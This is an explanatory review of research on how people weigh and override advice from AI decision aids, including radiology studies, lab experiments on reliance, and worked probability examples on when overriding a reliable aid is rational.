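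Professionals treat an aid's positive and negative verdicts differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative verdicts and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive verdicts in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that these verdicts were more reliable than they had thought, or they may just have become more willing to defer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities but had no reliability estimates with which to tell them apart. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the positive verdicts while others accepted nearly all of them.

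### Shared errors

Shared errors change the probabilities but not the rule. In the opening example, the person and the aid are both wrong in 2% of cases. If they were both wrong in 6%, only the aid would be right in 14% of cases and only the person in 4%. The difference between these two shares is always r − c, here 10 percentage points, however many errors they share. The aid would be right in 78% of their disagreements instead of 69%, so accepting would still be the better choice.

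For r, she needs the aid's reliability in the cases where she is 80% sure. If those cases are also hard for the aid, it might be right in only 75% of them, even though it is right in 90% of cases overall, and she should then override it.

### Wrong beliefs and poor use

The user described so far acts on her estimate. Real users also do this to some extent. In the ship experiments and in Biswas and colleagues' study, people accepted more advice or handed over more cases when they thought more highly of the aid. But a person can estimate an aid's reliability correctly and still use it badly.

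With the right data, a researcher can separate the loss caused by a wrong estimate from the loss caused by using that estimate poorly. For example, the user whose confidence is spread evenly and who thinks a 90% reliable aid is 75% reliable could be right 91% of the time with a correct estimate, and 88.75% of the time by making the best use of the estimate she has. If she is right only 85% of the time, the wrong estimate accounts for 2.25 percentage points of her loss and poor use accounts for the other 3.75.

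Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker and separate the loss from relying on the aid too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. A person's override rate doesn't measure the second loss. Two users of a 90% reliable aid may each override it in 10 cases out of 100, but the one who overrides its 10 errors will be right in all 100 cases, while the one who overrides 10 correct answers will be right in 80. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* also objects that researchers often confuse how much people rely on an aid with how good their decisions are.

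### Knowing the aid's accuracy and still not using it

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, came close to removing belief errors altogether. Students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and on each trial they could ask an algorithm for its answer, which took one second to appear. The researchers told them that it was right 70% of the time on easy and hard trials alike. Results from 162 students were as follows:

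| | Easy trials | Hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy in training, without the algorithm | 93–94% | 53% |
| Algorithm's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Trials on which students asked for its answer | 8% | 30–40% |
| Students' final accuracy | 95% | 61% |

The students asked for help mostly where the algorithm was better than they were, so they must have compared themselves with it. But they didn't ask often enough. If they had always followed it on hard trials, they would have scored 70% on them, about 9 points more than they did. When they did ask on a hard trial, they usually took the advice.

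Some of these students had never practiced hard trials and may have overrated themselves. In a further experiment, all 65 students practiced hard trials, and after each block a screen showed their own accuracy beside the algorithm's. About half also read that asking on every hard trial would get 70% of those trials right. They asked on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for students without this hint, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on hard trials was 65% with the hint and 63% without it.

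The one-second wait may have put some people off, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in two earlier experiments the advice appeared automatically and people who saw it were still right only 59–60% of the time on hard images. Some students seem to have given up points for other things they valued. Liang and colleagues suggest that some wanted to practice, and a number said they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

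Students may also have doubted the stated 70%. Liang and colleagues think some asked for help on easy trials, where they already knew the answer, to test the algorithm. Those who happened to see it fail in these early tests still asked for its help later on hard trials, perhaps because they knew to expect errors.

### A good aid and a poor one

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students inspected simulated products, half of which were faulty, with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. All the students first practiced with the aid for 80 trials and received feedback. Only half of them continued to receive feedback in the 200 trials that followed.

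The study reports performance as sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells faulty products from sound ones. The students' sensitivity on their own converts to about 81% correct, so one aid was more accurate than they were and the other was less accurate. The table adds two calculations, which assume that the students' errors were unrelated to the aid's. "Best possible use" is the accuracy of a user who knows the aid's reliability and follows it only when her confidence in her own judgment is lower than that reliability. The row below it accounts for how far the students actually shifted their standard for rejecting a product after each kind of advice.

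| | 90% aid, no feedback | 90% aid, feedback | 70% aid, no feedback | 70% aid, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible use | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Expected from the students' shifts | 91% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Actual accuracy with the aid | 84% | 89% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, the students shifted their standards about as much as a person would if they believed the better aid was 78% reliable and the poorer one 65%. With feedback, the figures were 89% and 73%. Even the largest underestimate, 78% for the 90% aid, should have lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, but the students lost 8. Most of the loss must have come from something other than underestimating the aid. Perhaps the students looked less carefully once the aid had offered an answer, or followed it inconsistently. These are rough calculations from group averages, and wide differences among students would also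 make actual accuracy lower than predicted.

A student who is only 55% sure of her own answer does better with advice that is right 70% of the time, so Wiczorek and Meyer go too far when they conclude that students with the poorer aid should have ignored it. But these students did worse with the aid than without it, so they weren't using it that way.

The students trusted the 90% aid about as much as they trusted themselves, although it clearly performed better than they did. Those who trusted their aid more after practice were more likely to follow its advice to pass a product (a correlation of .31), but self-confidence was unrelated to use. Feedback increased the use of both aids. Wiczorek and Meyer mention an increase in trust in their abstract, but they found none for either aid in their analysis. They suspect that people see the aid as a teammate, and so feel obliged both to take some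 of its advice and to contribute something themselves.

### Changing a belief to change behavior

Correlations can't show that a belief causes an override, but Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to change the belief. Students in the study used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favored physician-assisted suicide, and they could look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked it up, did worse than the equation, and greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

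In two experiments, feedback failed to make the students less overconfident. In a third, more thorough feedback comparing their confidence with their results reduced their overconfidence, and they then used the equation more and made better judgments. They had changed their beliefs about themselves, while the equation was as reliable as before, so correcting only their opinion of the equation might have achieved little. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain how much people use an aid, however. Self-confidence was unrelated to use in the inspection task, and Liang and colleagues' students underused the algorithm even when they could see their own scores.

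### Advice that people cannot easily ignore

An aid may slow people down even when they know it is useless. When students in the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues worked with one aid at a time, their accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect suggestions from the 50% reliable aid. They were right to disregard this aid, since it was no better than chance, but they responded more slowly with it than with no aid.

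The 82% reliable aid's errors lowered the students' accuracy, but its correct suggestions did not make them more efficient. Zhang and colleagues measured efficiency as a ratio that compares the whole distribution of response times with and without an aid, where 1 means that the aid neither helps nor hinders. With correct suggestions, the ratio did not differ significantly from 1. People who simply accepted a suggestion should have been faster, so the students were probably still examining each shape themselves.

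Once the aids alternated at random, their reliability had less effect on the students' decisions. The students may have lost track of which aid was which, and so held wrong beliefs about reliability, or they may have known but been unable to use that knowledge in the two seconds they had to respond. Zhang and colleagues did not ask for reliability estimates, so their results fit either explanation.

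### Radiologists who underweighted a better adviser

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; results first circulated in 2023) reports the largest test of how experts combine an AI's evidence with their own. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and gave the probability of each condition. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

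When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their probability estimates toward the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. A rational user with correct beliefs would never do worse on average with more information.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule in which a radiologist adds up two pieces of evidence on the scale of log odds:

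log odds with the AI = d × log odds without it + b × strength of the AI's evidence

A rational user would give both sources of evidence full weight (b = d = 1). The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. In the opening example, a user who is 80% sure of her answer receives contrary advice from a 90% reliable aid. Her confidence should fall to 31%, but with these weights it would fall only to 66%. A weight of 0.26 makes a 90% reliable aid's advice count as if the aid were 64% reliable.

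The radiologists may not have thought the AI was right 64% of the time. They had seen figures for its performance and 50 example cases, and in a survey at the end only 16% called it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had a mistaken view of the AI or reasoned badly from a correct one. Because "inaccurate" is vague, the survey can't rule out a moderate underestimate, but one large enough to explain the whole effect seems unlikely.

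The rule that fitted best also implied that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 30% chance. If the AI has detected nothing that she missed, her answer should stay at 30%. If she treats its prediction as fresh evidence, she will raise her answer to 62%, an error she could make even if she knew the AI's accuracy exactly. With the estimated weights she would raise it to about 40%, because underweighting the AI partly offsets this error.

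Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI's effect varied widely between radiologists, and 48% of them did better with it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit. According to a 2026 study by Martin that they cite, radiologists who more accurately assessed their own performance gained more.

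### When an override is reasonable

Suppose three people each override the same 90% reliable aid when they are 80% sure of their own answer. All three choose wrongly, but for different reasons:

| What she has seen | Her estimate | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 correct outputs in 10 | 67% | She was unlucky in the cases she saw |
| 90 correct outputs in 100 | 75% | Her estimate doesn't fit the evidence |
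| 90 correct outputs in 100 | 89% | She didn't act on her estimate |

The first woman acted rationally. An ideal learner with a flat prior would also estimate 67% after seeing 7 correct outputs in 10, and overriding is the correct decision given that estimate. About 7% of people who use a 90% reliable aid will see a record that poor or worse in their first 10 cases. She might have avoided the mistake if the maker had told her the true figure. If she had given it the weight of 16 cases, which is about the weight people seem to give a stated figure, her estimate would have been 82% and she should have accepted the advice.

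The second woman's override also follows from her belief, but the belief is hard to defend. An ideal learner who had expected 60% would arrive at 75% after that record only if she gave her expectation as much weight as 100 real cases. Few people know that much about an aid before they use it. Her estimate would be more reasonable if most of the errors had come at the end, which could mean the aid had broken down, or if she had reason to think the 100 cases were easier than the present one.

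The third woman's estimate is fine, and more evidence about the aid would not help her. She may still have a good reason to override it if she values practice, as some students in Liang and colleagues' study did, or if she would have to answer for an error in a way that the equal-cost assumption leaves out.

To tell these people apart, a researcher has to know what each one has seen as well as what she believes and does. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a blog post about a paper on experimental design, argues that researchers can blame a loss on bias only if participants had the information a rational person would need. Many experiments don't meet this condition. Kovach and colleagues point out that when nobody has told participants how accurate an aid is, there is no single correct amount by which its advice should change their minds.
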